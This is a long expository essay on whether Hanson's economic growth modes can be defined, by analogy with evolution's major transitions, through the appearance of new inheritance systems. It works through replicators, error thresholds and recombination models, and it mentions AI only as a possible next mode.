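# Evolution's major transitions as a model for economic growth modes, and whether AI would be the next one

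## Growth modes and the major transitions in evolution

A growth mode is a long period in which the world economy grows at a roughly steady exponential rate, far faster than in the period before. The economist Robin Hanson counts three in human history: foraging, farming and industry. A major transition is a large change in how life is organised or how it handles information. In 1995 the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry listed a few such changes, from the first cells to human language. The two ideas rest on very different evidence, but both treat history as long periods of ordinary change separated by a few breaks.

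Hanson distinguishes growth modes by how fast output grew. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry focused largely on changes in where organisms stored hereditary information and how they copied it to their descendants. One could similarly define a new growth mode as beginning when people gain a new way to pass on knowledge. Artificial intelligence (AI) is the obvious candidate to test against this definition, because many people expect it to speed up growth and it stores and copies what it has learned in an unfamiliar way.

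### Hanson's three modes

A quantity that grows exponentially takes the same time to double whatever its size. If the doubling time is T years, after t years the quantity has multiplied by 2^(t/T). A doubling time of 15 years means growth of about 4.7% a year, and one of 1,000 years means about 0.07% a year.

Hanson applies this to world product, the market value of all the goods and services that people produce. His blog post *The Growth Groove Game* gives the history in round numbers. About two million years ago, the ancestors of modern humans began to multiply as hunter-gatherers, and their number doubled roughly every 250,000 years. About ten thousand years ago, people took up farming, and the doubling time fell to roughly 1,000 years. About two hundred years ago, industry spread, and world product began to double about every 15 years. Farming growth was therefore 250 times as fast as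 foraging growth, and industrial growth was about 67 times as fast as farming growth. At the foraging rate, a population of 100,000 gains about seven people in a 25-year generation.

Hanson argues that two tendencies roughly cancel within a growth mode. People use up the easiest ideas, which slows growth, while a larger economy tries out more ideas, which speeds it up. Most inventions help to keep a mode going without changing its growth rate. Only a very few changes have altered the rate, and they did so quickly by the standards of the time. In his 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson estimated that the switch to farming took a few millennia and the switch to industry a few centuries, each much less than the time the economy had been taking to double.

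### Where the numbers come from

J. Bradford DeLong, an economic historian at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated the world product series that Hanson uses. He set out his method in 1998 and reprinted it as Equitable Growth's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present [1998]* (2014). It combines estimates of total population with "largely-Malthusian" estimates of income per head. In a Malthusian economy, extra output feeds more people instead of making them richer, so income per head stays close to subsistence. For almost its whole length, the series therefore mainly tracks population.

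The population figures get less reliable the further back they go. DeLong found that most long-run estimates agree closely, but one estimate for around 5000 BC differs from the others by a factor of about eight. That is three doublings, and the entire farming mode contains only seven or eight doublings. The figures back to 10,000 BC come from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. In a passage reproduced in Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, they admitted that they had occasionally just "pulled numbers out of the sky."

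For the time before 10,000 BC, Hanson replaced DeLong's figures, which went back to one author's speculations of 1960, with two newer estimates. The first, from genetic evidence, is a population of about 10,000 some two million years ago, and the second is about half a million, which he dated to 750,000 BC. The population at the start of farming, some 4 million, gives a third point. The population doubled about every 220,000 years between the first two points and about every 250,000 years between the last two. These similar rates fit steady growth well, but growth could have varied greatly between the points, and the geneticists on whom Hanson relied claimed only that they could not reject exponential growth. The estimate of a 250-fold acceleration at the start of farming is therefore much less certain than that of a 67-fold acceleration at the start of industry.

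### The fitted values

The round numbers summarise a statistical exercise. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, a working paper that he revised twice in 2000, fitted two formulas to 54 data points. In the simpler one, world product is a sum of exponential terms, as if an old economy and a new one grew side by side without touching. The other formula joins an old sector x and a new sector y by what economists call a constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

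C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When a = 1, this is the plain sum. A larger a makes the switch sharper, which Hanson reads as the new mode replacing the old one, and a value near zero makes it slow, with the two modes supporting each other. He estimated a at 2.4 for the arrival of farming and 0.094 for the arrival of industry. These estimates fit the fact that farmers and foragers competed for the same land, whereas industry improved farming and farming released workers for industry.

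The May 2000 revision gives these doubling times, in years. The ratios in the last two rows follow from them.

| | Rounded | Sum of four exponentials | CES combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 250,000 | 230,000 | 224,000 |
| Farming | 1,000 | 860 | 909 |
| Unnamed mode, dominant from 1730 to 1903 | none | 58 | none |
| Industry | 15 | 15 | 6.3 |
| Speed-up, foraging to farming | 250 | 267 | 246 |
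| Speed-up, farming to industry | 67 | 57 | 144 |

The rounded values stay close to the fitted ones for foraging and farming, but not for industry. The sum of exponentials reproduces industry's familiar 15-year doubling time, but only with an extra mode that Hanson found hard to interpret and suspected was there to smooth the curve. The CES formula needs no extra mode, but it puts industry's underlying doubling time at 6.3 years and has the new mode overtake the old one only in 2020, so the recent 15-year doubling time belongs to the middle of a long transition. Hanson preferred this version, though one of its implications has not held up. At the moment of overtaking, the formula makes the growth rate the average of the two modes' rates, about 5.5% a year, but the world economy grew at around 3% in the years before 2020.

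The data do not clearly favor either formula. Both have the same number of free parameters, and their average errors are 1.8% for the sum and 1.7% for the CES combination. When Hanson fitted each formula only to data up to 1900, the sum predicted that world product would grow 35-fold over the next century and the CES combination predicted 22-fold; it actually grew 37-fold. A hyperbola, a single curve that accelerates continuously and reaches infinity at a finite date, did much worse, with an error of 10% and a prediction of an infinite economy in 2004. A later review, *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, also found very little support for the hyperbola, and concluded that one can be confident that the growth rate rose around the Industrial Revolution. The case for at least one sharp break is therefore good, but the number of modes since 1700 and the speed of the present one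 depend on which formula is used.

Hanson then estimated what a further break would look like if it resembled the earlier ones. For this he added a still older mode, the growth of the largest animal brains, which doubled in size about every 34 million years. Applying each past speed-up to industry's doubling time of 6.3 years gave a next doubling time of 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. In May 2000 he thought it "hard to escape the conclusion" that a very dramatic change was likely within a century. In the abstract he attached to the final version in December, he wrote that the record only "weakly" suggests a new mode, with a doubling time of days. The weaker wording suits a sample of three, one of which does not measure economic output.

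A new mode also shows up late in the growth record, and this second limit matters more for the question of definition. In Hanson's example, a mode with a doubling time of 2.3 weeks becomes noticeable in 2041. It raises the growth rate by less than 0.4% of its previous value in 2040, a change that any ordinary business cycle would hide, and by 6% in 2041. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the two million years up to 2040. The dates are only illustrative, but anyone who waited for the growth figures would learn of such a mode roughly when it arrived.

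### The eight transitions of 1995

Maynard Smith and Szathmáry wanted to explain why some lineages became more complex. Evolutionary theory gives no reason to expect lineages to grow more complex over time, and most do not, yet animals and plants are plainly more complex than single cells. *The major evolutionary transitions* (Szathmáry and Maynard Smith, 1995), a summary of their book for *Nature*, suggests that a series of major transitions may have brought about the increase, and that these "involved changes in the way information is stored and transmitted."

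The table lists Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's eight transitions. Its last column draws mostly on *The evolution of information in the major transitions* (2006), in which the biologists Jablonka and Lamb examine each transition in turn. The two entries that begin "Nothing obvious" are a stricter reading than that of Maynard Smith and Szathmáry, who associated all eight with some change in how organisms store, transmit or interpret information.

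| | Before | After | What changed in the storage or copying of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Replicating molecules | Populations of molecules in compartments (protocells) | Nothing obvious in the copying itself; molecules in one compartment now pass to its offspring together |
| 2 | Independent genes | Chromosomes | Linked genes copy at the same time |
| 3 | RNA as both gene and enzyme | DNA as gene, proteins as enzymes | A more stable molecule takes over storage, and a genetic code translates its sequence into proteins |
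| 4 | Prokaryotes (cells without a nucleus, such as bacteria) | Eukaryotes (cells with a nucleus) | Most DNA moves into the nucleus, and a new form of cell division gives each daughter cell an identical set of genes |
| 5 | Asexual clones | Sexual populations | A given parental gene reaches a given offspring with a chance of 50%, where it was nearly 100%, and separate lineages exchange genes |
| 6 | Single-celled eukaryotes | Multicellular organisms with differentiated cells | DNA copies as before; cells also pass their specialised state on to daughter cells, more reliably than single-celled ancestors did |
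| 7 | Solitary individuals | Colonies with castes that do not reproduce | Nothing obvious |
| 8 | Primate societies | Human societies with language | Spoken symbols carry knowledge between people, outside the genes |

Ants and honeybees are the standard examples of the seventh transition. A worker ant gives up reproduction, but the queen's genes are copied just as a solitary insect's are, and Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's explanations (kinship, enforcement and reciprocity) all ultimately concern genes. Jablonka and Lamb would add a non-genetic explanation, social learning, in which animals in a group stay together because they have learned the same behaviour from one another. But their evidence comes mainly from birds and mammals, and they suggest only that the explanation might extend to social insects.

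The changes listed in the column differ a good deal in size. Linking genes into a chromosome improved how existing information was passed on. The mechanism in the sixth transition was already old, because single cells passed some information about their state to their daughters. Jablonka and Lamb set the third and eighth transitions apart from the others. In both, a new type of information and the means to process it appeared inside an entity that otherwise stayed what it was, a cell in the case of DNA and a social group in the case of language. Most of the remaining transitions joined units that once reproduced separately into a larger whole, and some biologists now treat this joining as the defining feature of a major transition. If growth modes have a counterpart in the 1995 list, it is the origins of DNA and language, two of the eight transitions.

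Jablonka and Lamb also argued that if the hallmark of a transition is a change in how organisms store, transmit and process information, the nervous system should be on the list, because it carried signals between cells in a quite new way. They admitted that they had overlooked it themselves because nerves transmit information within one individual, while biologists of heredity study what passes between individuals. They considered this a poor excuse. The distinction between the two kinds of transmission is still worth keeping in a definition of growth modes, since a device can process information very fast and pass nothing on to its successors.

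### The revised list of 2015

Twenty years after the book, Szathmáry's *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0* (2015) shortened the list to seven entries: protocells; the genetic code and translation, which came with the prokaryotic cell; the eukaryotic cell; plastids, the bodies inside plant and algal cells that carry out photosynthesis; multicellular plants, animals and fungi; animal societies with non-reproductive castes; and human societies with natural language.

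The list is shorter partly because each transition is now split into phases: a higher-level unit forms, maintains itself, and then evolves further. The origin of chromosomes is no longer listed separately because it counts as the last phase in the origin of protocells. Plastids are now a separate entry, because a well-established eukaryotic cell took them in long after it had acquired mitochondria, which supply its energy.

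Szathmáry dropped sex from the list and gave two arguments for doing so: mating pairs do not become parts of anything larger, the way cells become parts of a body, and they do not produce further mating pairs as units. He added that sex seems to have arisen together with the eukaryotic cell, so it can count as part of that transition, and he left open whether the demotion would last. Neither of the two arguments concerns information. By the measure of the 1995 summary, sex has one of the strongest claims to a place on the list, since it changed which genes an offspring receives and how many lineages they come from. Plastids, by contrast, are on the list without having brought any new kind of inheritance. In his column for new types of information storage, use and transmission, Szathmáry gave them the same entry as the eukaryotic cell, a genome made up of compartments that work together.

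He kept information as a criterion, holding that a new inheritance system is arguably present in some form in every transition on the list. For the insect colonies, he named animal signalling and social learning. But "in some form" is so loose a standard that the criterion excludes very little, and anyone who applies the idea to economic history needs a stricter standard.

### A growth mode defined by inheritance

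The proposal defines a growth mode by the opening of a new inheritance channel, and not by growth figures alone. An inheritance channel, also called an inheritance system, is a store of information together with the process that copies it to successors. The definition also needs criteria for when a channel counts as new. A mode would begin when a society gains a new channel, and faster growth would be an effect to look for afterwards. This view combines several authors' work. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry supply the criterion and, as *Transitions in cognitive evolution* reads them, a reason to think it important, which is that a change in the basis of inheritance alters what can evolve later. Hanson supplies the modes. He comes nearest to the proposal when he asks which features sustain each mode, with language, writing and printing among the candidates, though his own guesses are more about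 how innovations spread. Such a definition would let us judge a candidate for the next mode decades before its growth shows in output statistics. We can already examine what a printing press or an AI system stores, how faithfully the copies match the original, and who or what receives them. This is useful only if new channels and accelerations coincided in the past, and one difficulty is that Hanson's 2008 article ranks writing, one of the clearest cases of a new store of knowledge, among the great innovations that did not change the growth rate.

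## What counts as a new inheritance system

Biologists' criterion for the major transitions is too loose for economic history, and a stricter one has to start with a definition of copying.

### Replicators

Richard Dawkins introduced the term "replicator" in 1976 for things that give rise to copies of themselves. His two examples were genes and memes. Memes are cultural traits, such as words and songs, that people copy from one another. But many things multiply without passing anything on. In *The evolution of replicators* (2000), Szathmáry uses Maynard Smith's example of fire. Fire spreads by lighting more fire, but its colour and temperature depend on present conditions, not on whether a match or a burner started it.

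In *A New Replicator*, Zachar and Szathmáry (2010) define copying as a process in which a change to the original can reappear in the new one. This definition distinguishes genes from fires. They call the part of a thing whose changes can reappear in this way its genotype, whether or not it consists of DNA. If a mutation replaces one base in a DNA molecule, the molecule's descendants carry the new base. If someone replaces a carbon atom with a heavier isotope, the descendants still contain ordinary carbon. So the order of the bases is part of the genotype, but the isotope is not. Similarly, someone copying a handwritten book reproduces a changed word but not a wine stain.

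A copy must also be able to serve as an original. For decades every British stamp carried the Queen's head, but the head was not replicating. As Zachar and Szathmáry point out, the printed head does nothing to produce new heads. The stamps came from a common source, not from one another, so a scratch on one stamp would not appear on the next ones printed.

### Limited and unlimited heredity

Some things meet this definition but can carry only a few messages. A prion is a misfolded protein that makes normal proteins of the same kind misfold too. Prions come in several strains, though biologists first thought they could pass on only one bit of information, normal or infectious. An experiment that Zachar and Szathmáry describe suggests that new strains arise as prions multiply, and that some spread when a drug holds the others back. But a protein can misfold in only a limited number of ways.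 Maynard Smith and Szathmáry call this limited heredity. In a 1997 paper they reserved the term unlimited heredity for replicators whose possible types far outnumber the individuals that exist.

This comparison is slightly odd because it makes heredity depend on the size of the population. In Zachar and Szathmáry's simplified version, heredity is unlimited whenever the number of individuals, N, is no larger than the number of possible types, S. Suppose a species of bird can learn any of thirty songs, and its population shrinks to twenty singers with one song each. By this definition, its heredity would become unlimited just because the population shrank. *The Transition to Minimal Consciousness through the Evolution of Associative Learning* gives a better test, which is that the possible variants must far exceed the number of challenges the system is likely to face. Only then can useful traits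 persist and improvements build up over the long run.

Both the genetic code and language reach this level by arranging a small set of discrete units in sequence. With n kinds of unit and a sequence k units long, the number of possible messages is n^k. Szathmáry compares this with a system that passes on only how much of each unit it contains, as a droplet made of several kinds of fat molecule might do when it splits. The order of the units is then lost, and the number of possible messages is at most

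(n + k − 1)! / ((n − 1)! k!)

With four kinds of unit and a length of 10, there are 1,048,576 sequences but only 286 compositions, which ignore order. At a length of 100, there are about 10^60 sequences but only 176,851 compositions. Real systems that inherit only composition would have even fewer states to pass on, because many compositions would not be stable.

Another advantage of discrete units is that the same machinery can copy any message. All DNA sequences are about equally stable, and the same enzymes copy them all. Before such molecules existed, the content of a message and the means of copying it were the same thing. *Conditions for Major Transitions in Biological and Cultural Evolution* (Turney 2018) gives the example of a molecule that speeds up its own production. Almost any change to the molecule stops the reaction, so it can pass on very few variants. In modern cells, DNA's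 four bases are read three at a time, which gives 64 triplets that stand for twenty amino acids and a stop signal. A cell can build a new protein from a new sequence of triplets without any new machinery.

Language combines smaller units into larger ones at two levels. Kirby (2017), in *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure*, explains that speakers combine a few meaningless sounds into a large vocabulary and then combine words into phrases whose meaning follows from their parts. Thirty sounds in strings of five give about 24 million possible words, though any real language permits only a fraction of them. Most readers will never have seen Kirby's example of a phrase, "cyan pentagon," but will understand it at once. Vervet monkeys' alarm calls have no such structure. Each call is independent of the others, so the shortest description of the system is a list of the calls.

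Combining units also makes a large stock of messages easier to learn. In computer simulations that began in the late 1990s, Kirby and others had artificial agents learn a language from a sample of earlier agents' output, then produce a sample for the next agents to learn from. The first agents learned random pairings of signals and meanings, but over many generations these gave way to languages with rules. Learners can work out a rule from enough examples, while a random pairing is lost unless every learner encounters it. Up to a point, smaller samples led the agents to develop rules faster. Kirby takes seriously the objection that the programmers had built a preference for rules into the learning software, but notes that very different kinds of software gave the same result and that the size of the sample also mattered.

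### Jablonka and Lamb's four systems

In their 2005 book *Evolution in Four Dimensions*, Jablonka and Lamb distinguish four inheritance systems: genetic, epigenetic, behavioural and symbolic. The genetic system is DNA. According to *Extended evolutionary psychology*, the epigenetic system includes chemical changes to DNA and its packaging, substances the mother leaves in the egg, and cell structures that act as templates for themselves. The behavioural system covers what animals pass on by social learning, with or without imitation, and through the habitats they construct. For instance, young zebra finches learn their song from their parents, and young primates learn to forage and use tools by watching others. The symbolic system consists of language and other shared symbols.

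Inheritance systems differ greatly in how much information they can carry. Cell membranes are a clear case of limited heredity because there are only a few kinds to inherit. A membrane grows by taking in particular proteins, including more of the equipment that brings them in. This information is vital to the cell. Zachar and Szathmáry note that moving the equipment between a cell's membranes could completely disrupt the cell without changing a single gene. Szathmáry also classes simple forms of cultural copying as limited, and human culture as unlimited because it depends on language.

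Jablonka and Lamb's four inheritance systems do not include a separate one for writing, which would fall under the symbolic system with speech. If only these four counted, humans would have gained no new system since language, so neither farming nor industry could have begun with one. Defining growth modes by inheritance therefore requires finer divisions and a reason for drawing them.

### The inheritance of acquired traits

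People often say that culture differs from genes because it passes on acquired traits. A blacksmith can teach his children a better way to temper steel, but they do not inherit the strength he gained from his work. The biologist Ernst Mayr called the inheritance of new variation induced by the environment "soft inheritance", and *Biochemistry and physiology within the framework of the extended synthesis* connects some epigenetic changes to it.

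The contrast is less sharp than it looks, because on the definition of copying above, every replicator with a genotype passes on acquired changes. A mutation is itself a change that a DNA molecule has acquired. If cutting off mice's tails made their young tailless, Zachar and Szathmáry would count the state of the tail as part of the mouse's genotype, though not of its genome. So the useful distinction is between the kinds of change that can enter the store. Mutations occur whether or not they help. A technique can enter a culture because somebody tried it and saw that it worked, and people unrelated to the inventor can take it up in the same year.

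This probably explains much of why culture changes faster than genes. But it is a poor test of whether something is an inheritance system, since DNA, the standard example, has very little of it.

### The error threshold

A channel that could carry any number of messages is of little use if the copies are too inaccurate. In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how accurate they have to be. Suppose that a message has L units and that each unit has a probability u of going wrong when something copies it. A whole copy is then correct with probability (1 − u)^L, which is close to e^(−uL) when u is small. Suppose also that the correct message leaves s copies for every copy that a faulty version leaves. The correct message can hold its own only if this advantage makes up for the copies it loses to error, so s × e^(−uL) must be greater than 1. Taking logarithms gives

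L < ln(s)/u

The longest message that selection can preserve is about ln(s) divided by the error rate per unit, where s is how many times better the correct message reproduces than faulty versions. When s is about 2.7, ln(s) is 1, so the limit is about 100 units at an error rate of 1 in 100 and about a billion units at 1 in a billion. If the correct message has only a 5% advantage, ln(s) is about 0.05, and an error rate of 1 in 100 limits the message to about five units. In longer messages, errors arise faster than selection can remove them, and the faulty versions swamp the original.

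In early life, a replicating molecule without enzymes to correct errors could be only about 100 units long, far too short to encode such an enzyme. Part of the solution may be that many errors do no harm. In 2005 Ádám Kun, Mauro Santos and Szathmáry studied real ribozymes, which are RNA molecules that act as enzymes, and estimated that an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would allow a length of 7,000 units or more. The simple formula with ln(s) near 1 allows only 1,000, because it gives the length at which one exact sequence survives, and an RNA molecule can often still work when its sequence changes.

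The same qualification matters a great deal for culture. Scribes handed down whole books, although by the formula a copyist who got one letter in 1,000 wrong could preserve only about half a page. Most misspellings leave a sentence readable, and a reader who knows the language can correct many of the others or check them against a second copy. The only form of repair in Eigen's model is selection, which is wasteful because it discards entire messages. For a craft skill, it is unclear what one unit of the message would be. Only the relation between the quantities carries over from the formula. Less accurate copying shortens the message that can last, so a channel with better copying can sustain knowledge that a worse one would lose.

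### Five tests

These ideas suggest five tests for a new inheritance system. The tests draw on Zachar and Szathmáry's definition of copying, Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's unlimited heredity, and Eigen's threshold, but none of these researchers proposed them as a set.

1. A separate store. The information can change while the contents of the older channels stay the same.
2. A copying route of its own. A change in the store reappears in later copies without first passing through an older channel.
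3. Unlimited heredity. The possible messages far outnumber the situations that the system is likely to meet.
4. Enough fidelity. The copies are accurate enough for improvements to accumulate.
5. Selection on content. Some variants spread more widely than others because of what they encode.

The tests of store and copying route decide whether a channel is new. The other tests decide whether it can support improvement without a fixed limit. Selection on content is a separate test because accurate copying does not guarantee it. *Inevitability of the emergence and persistence of genetic parasites* gives heredity, variability and differential reproduction as the three properties any evolvable system must have. Zachar and Szathmáry add that the variation must affect something selection can act on. If everyone lost the key to an encrypted file, the file could still be copied perfectly from one backup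 drive to another, but selection could not favour one version over another for its content.

Turney would regard this list as too short. He argues that variation, heredity and selection produce only a limited kind of evolution, and that a continuing stream of new solutions also requires wholes to split, parts to join into new wholes, and the parts of a whole to cooperate. He checks his conditions against fifteen transitions in biology and culture and finds that the conditions can account for these transitions. This is fairly weak support, because he looks only for conditions that make a transition possible and does not check systems that met the conditions and then stagnated. But he may well be right that an inheritance system can satisfy all five tests and still run out of new things to produce. The tests show only that a channel could sustain open-ended improvement.

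The table applies the tests to five cases that predate computers.

| | DNA | Ape imitation | Language | Writing | Domesticated seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate store | Yes, the order of the bases | Yes, memory | Yes, though in the same brains | Yes, marks on clay or paper | Only from the farmer's point of view |
| Copying route of its own | Yes, with enzymes that DNA encodes | Yes, watching and practising | Yes, speaking and listening | Partly, since people must do the copying | Only from the farmer's point of view |
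| Unlimited heredity | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, through the plant's DNA |
| Enough fidelity | Yes | Only for simple skills | Yes for words and rules, less so for long exact texts | Yes | Yes |
| Selection on content | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes | Yes, when farmers choose what to sow |

DNA passes every test, as expected, because the tests largely describe it. It also shows that "a copying route of its own" cannot mean copying without help, because enzymes copy the DNA in living cells. Cells build those enzymes from instructions in DNA, so nucleic acids and proteins replicate only together, as Zachar and Szathmáry put it.

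Ape imitation stores and copies information outside the genes, but it cannot transmit many different messages. How accurately apes copy is harder to judge. By Eigen's formula, a short message can tolerate a high error rate, so apes may copy accurately enough to keep the few techniques they have, but not accurately enough to build longer ones from them.

Language can count as having a separate store, even though it uses the same brains as imitation, because the contents of the two can vary independently. For example, two people may have identical manual skills but know entirely different stories. Szathmáry was unsure how far the comparison with genes goes. When he classified replicators by whether they rest on a store, he ticked genes and put a question mark beside human memes.

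His doubt is understandable, because listeners seldom record speech word for word. They work out what the speaker meant and later put it in their own words, so some theorists conclude that culture does not involve copying at all. Zachar and Szathmáry reply that reconstruction can still reproduce a pattern. Two speakers' brains may represent the same grammar rule quite differently, but if both follow the rule, it has passed from one to the other. Their reply is enough here, because when a speaker changes a story, the change tends to turn up in the listener's version, which is all the definition of copying requires.

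### New to nature or new to a society

Whether domesticated seed counts as a new inheritance system depends on what "new" means. Farmers who sow grain from their best plants improve the crop over many generations, and their children inherit it. Biologically, the system is not new, because the information is stored in the plant's DNA and copied through the plant's reproduction, both of which are far older than farming. For the farmers, however, seed stores useful information outside human genes and memory and has its own way of making copies, and it passes all five tests.

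Seed is better described as an old inheritance system that people learned to steer than as a new one. The proposal to define growth modes by inheritance refers to a society gaining a new channel, which seems to favour the farmers' point of view, from which seed was new. But by that standard, every tamed animal and every jar of yeast would add a channel. Counting seed also stretches the idea of inheriting knowledge, since nobody can learn from a grain of wheat what generations of selection have put there, and the knowledge of when to sow it still has to travel by word of mouth. If seed is counted as an old system, it cannot be the new channel that began the farming mode.

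### Why writing is the hard case

A text exists outside anyone's brain and can outlast everyone who knew what it contained. No earlier means of passing on language had this property, so writing passes the test of a separate store more clearly than language does. Its copying is less clearly separate. Before printing and photography, people had to copy each text by hand, and people still have to read a text before it has any effect. If copying depends on human brains, writing may be only an aid to language.

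Zachar and Szathmáry discuss a similar puzzle about birds' nests. Nests multiply as birds do, and some biologists have asked, half seriously, whether a bird is a nest's way of making another nest. Zachar and Szathmáry call the nest a dependent replicator because a bird can start the cycle of reproduction by itself, while a nest can take part only with a nesting bird. They also call it non-informational because chicks raised in a nest whose twigs have been rearranged will still build ordinary nests.

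Texts are as dependent as nests, but they do carry information. If a copyist writes a wrong word, later copyists may repeat it through a whole family of manuscripts. Dependence alone does not disqualify a replicator. Prions multiply only while genes keep supplying fresh protein, and Zachar and Szathmáry remark that a nest by itself is no less a replicator than DNA without enzymes. Texts still differ from DNA because DNA encodes the enzymes that copy it, whereas children mostly learn to read and write from other people, through speech and example. If every literate person in a society died, its books could not teach the survivors to read.

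Writing has a copying route of its own if a text can be copied without passing through the older channel, language in somebody's mind. Strictly, it can, because someone can copy a page letter by letter in a language he does not know, and a later reader who knows the language can recover the whole message. Nobody can retell a story without learning at least its sounds. Writing therefore passes the test, though narrowly, because it still needs the copyist's eye and hand.

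Writing depends on language more when it is read than when it is copied. Linear A, a script of Bronze Age Crete, survives on hundreds of clay objects, and anyone who can draw can copy the signs. But nobody has deciphered it, so what the tablets say can't influence what people do or give anyone a reason to copy one tablet rather than another. Writing is thus a new store whose means of copying is borrowed but independent of language, and its contents matter only while an older inheritance system keeps supplying readers. It counts as a new inheritance system if the only requirement is that changes in the store persist from copy to copy, but as an extension of language if a new channel must work without the older ones.

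## The view that each growth mode rests on a new way to inherit knowledge

A new way to inherit knowledge can start a growth mode only if how people copy knowledge affects how fast it grows. Inheritance has a similar effect in a biological model from 1999, in which the physicist David MacKay calculated that a population with sexual reproduction could adapt thousands of times as fast as one that relied on mutation alone, although both stored their information in the same kind of genes.

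### How recombination speeds up evolution

In sexual reproduction, recombination gives a child a mixture of its parents' genes. Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, describes MacKay's model in order to criticise it. A genome in the model is a string of G bits, each good or bad, and an individual's fitness is the number of good bits. The population doubles in each generation, and the less fit half then dies before reproducing.

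Without recombination, a child is a copy of one parent with a few mutations. If two useful mutations arise in different individuals, they stay in competing family lines, and no individual has both unless one of them arises again in the other line. Selection can therefore only choose between whole genomes. Keeping the better half of them each generation provides one bit of information, equivalent to the answer to one yes-or-no question, and MacKay found that such a population gains at most about that much. The geneticist Motoo Kimura had reached the same figure in 1961. He equated the information gained when a gene variant takes over a population with the number of deaths selection needs to spread it. According to *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011), this relation holds very generally for asexual populations but fails with recombination.

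To see why it fails, suppose the G bits start out random, like coin tosses. The number of good bits then averages G/2, with a standard deviation of √G/2. Removing the lower half of the population raises the average by about 0.8 standard deviations. The survivors vary less than the original population did, but their children vary widely again, because some happen to inherit the better parts of both parents' genomes and others the worse parts. The next round of selection therefore has almost as much variation to work on, so the gain stays on the order of √G bits per generation.

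If G is 100 million, √G is 10,000 and the standard deviation is 5,000. The first round of selection adds about 4,000 good bits to the average genome. Later rounds add about 3,000 each, until good bits predominate and the variation shrinks. If the population is large enough not to lose good bits by chance, replacing the 50 million bad bits takes about 25,000 generations, compared with 50 million generations at 1 bit per generation.

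Recombination also raises the amount of information that can survive copying errors. If each bit goes wrong with probability u, errors destroy on the order of uG bits per generation. Without recombination, the gain of 1 bit can make up for this only while G is below about 1/u, which is essentially the error threshold. With recombination, the gain of √G bits can make up for it while G is below about 1/u². At one error in 10,000, the limit is therefore about 10,000 bits without recombination and about 100 million with it. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in the blog post *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* for a limit of about 1 bit per generation, but then added that a simulation with sexual reproduction did not match his result. Wei Dai, a programmer, rewrote the simulation and found that the amount of information it could support rose with the inverse square of the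 mutation rate, as MacKay's result implies.

### Whether the square root applies to real organisms

Worden considers MacKay's model too unrealistic to apply to any living species. He objects mainly to its assumption that each bit adds to fitness independently of the others. A protein works only if its chain of amino acids folds into the right shape, and nobody can predict that shape by adding up the effects of single DNA bases. A series of chemical reactions in a cell also stops if any one of its enzymes fails.

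Worden defends a limit he derived in 1995. If couples have N offspring on average, a species gains no more than about log₂(N/2) bits per generation in the long run, with or without sex. That is 1 bit for four offspring and 3 bits for sixteen. However, Worden counts information that shows in bodies and behaviour, while MacKay counts good bits in the genome. By Worden's measure, a population that was half blue-eyed and half brown-eyed gains one bit when everyone has blue eyes. He regards MacKay's measure as meaningless because no observer could tell which bits are good. He also concedes that his own proof was not rigorous.

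His point about enzymes is weaker than it looks, because selection in MacKay's model depends only on how individuals rank. If each good bit multiplied fitness by the same factor instead of adding to it, the ranking and the result would stay the same. The difficulty arises instead when the value of one bit depends on the others, a dependence biologists call epistasis.

*How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (Peck and Waxman, 2025) uses a standard model to show how much epistasis, or interaction between sites in the genome, can matter. In the model, a population with a genome of 5 million sites, each with four possible bases, starts from a random sequence and evolves by mutation and selection. If the sites do not affect one another, about three quarters of them start with the wrong base, and evolution eventually corrects them all. If every site affects every other,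 evolution stops after about ln(3L − 1) helpful mutations, where L is the number of sites, because any further single change would make the organism worse. For 5 million sites, that is about 17 mutations. Only about one site in 300,000 has changed, so the genome contains almost no information about what the environment requires.

Real organisms fall between these extremes, and some traits come fairly close to MacKay's assumption. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, note that genome-wide studies commonly find traits influenced by many genes, each with a small effect. They also prove a general bound on how much information selection can add per generation, and find that selection is most efficient when it acts weakly on each gene. Gains on the order of √G are therefore much more plausible for a trait such as height than for how a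 protein folds.

Knowledge varies in a similar way. Learning about another edible plant helps a forager whatever else she knows, so she can add together what several teachers know. But the parts of a boat have to fit one another, and a builder who combines halves of two good designs may end up with a boat that sinks. Learning from many people should therefore speed up the growth of some kinds of knowledge far more than others.

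MacKay's result also supports a broader claim than the proposal makes, that improving an existing channel of inheritance might start a growth mode just as well as adding a new one. Recombination changes how organisms copy an existing store of information and doesn't create a separate one, so it fails the first of the five tests for a new inheritance system, but in MacKay's result it can still multiply the speed of evolution by thousands.

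### From faster learning to a growth rate

MacKay's populations gain a fairly constant number of bits per generation, but a growth mode requires growth at a constant percentage rate. The illustrative model below makes explicit the extra assumption needed to get constant percentage growth. Its values are not estimates.

Suppose that a society copies its knowledge once every T years. For a craft that parents teach their children, T is a generation. In each cycle, people add a share b to what they know and lose a share e in copying. Knowledge is then multiplied by (1 + b)(1 − e) per cycle, so

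doubling time = T ln 2 / ln[(1 + b)(1 − e)]

The table keeps b at 2% and varies the other two quantities.

| Copying cycle, T | Loss per cycle, e | What happens to knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 2% | Halves about every 43,000 years |
| 25 years | 1.5% | Doubles about every 3,700 years |
| 25 years | 0.5% | Doubles about every 1,170 years |
| 25 years | 0 | Doubles about every 875 years |
| 1 year | 0.5% | Doubles about every 47 years |

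More accurate copying matters most when losses nearly cancel gains. Reducing the loss from 2% to 1.5% turns a slow decline into growth, but reducing it from 0.5% to zero shortens the doubling time only from 1,170 years to 875. In this model, better copying could explain the farming mode's doubling time of about 1,000 years but not industry's 15 years. Even with perfect copying, people would have to add 2% to their knowledge about every five months to double it in 15 years.

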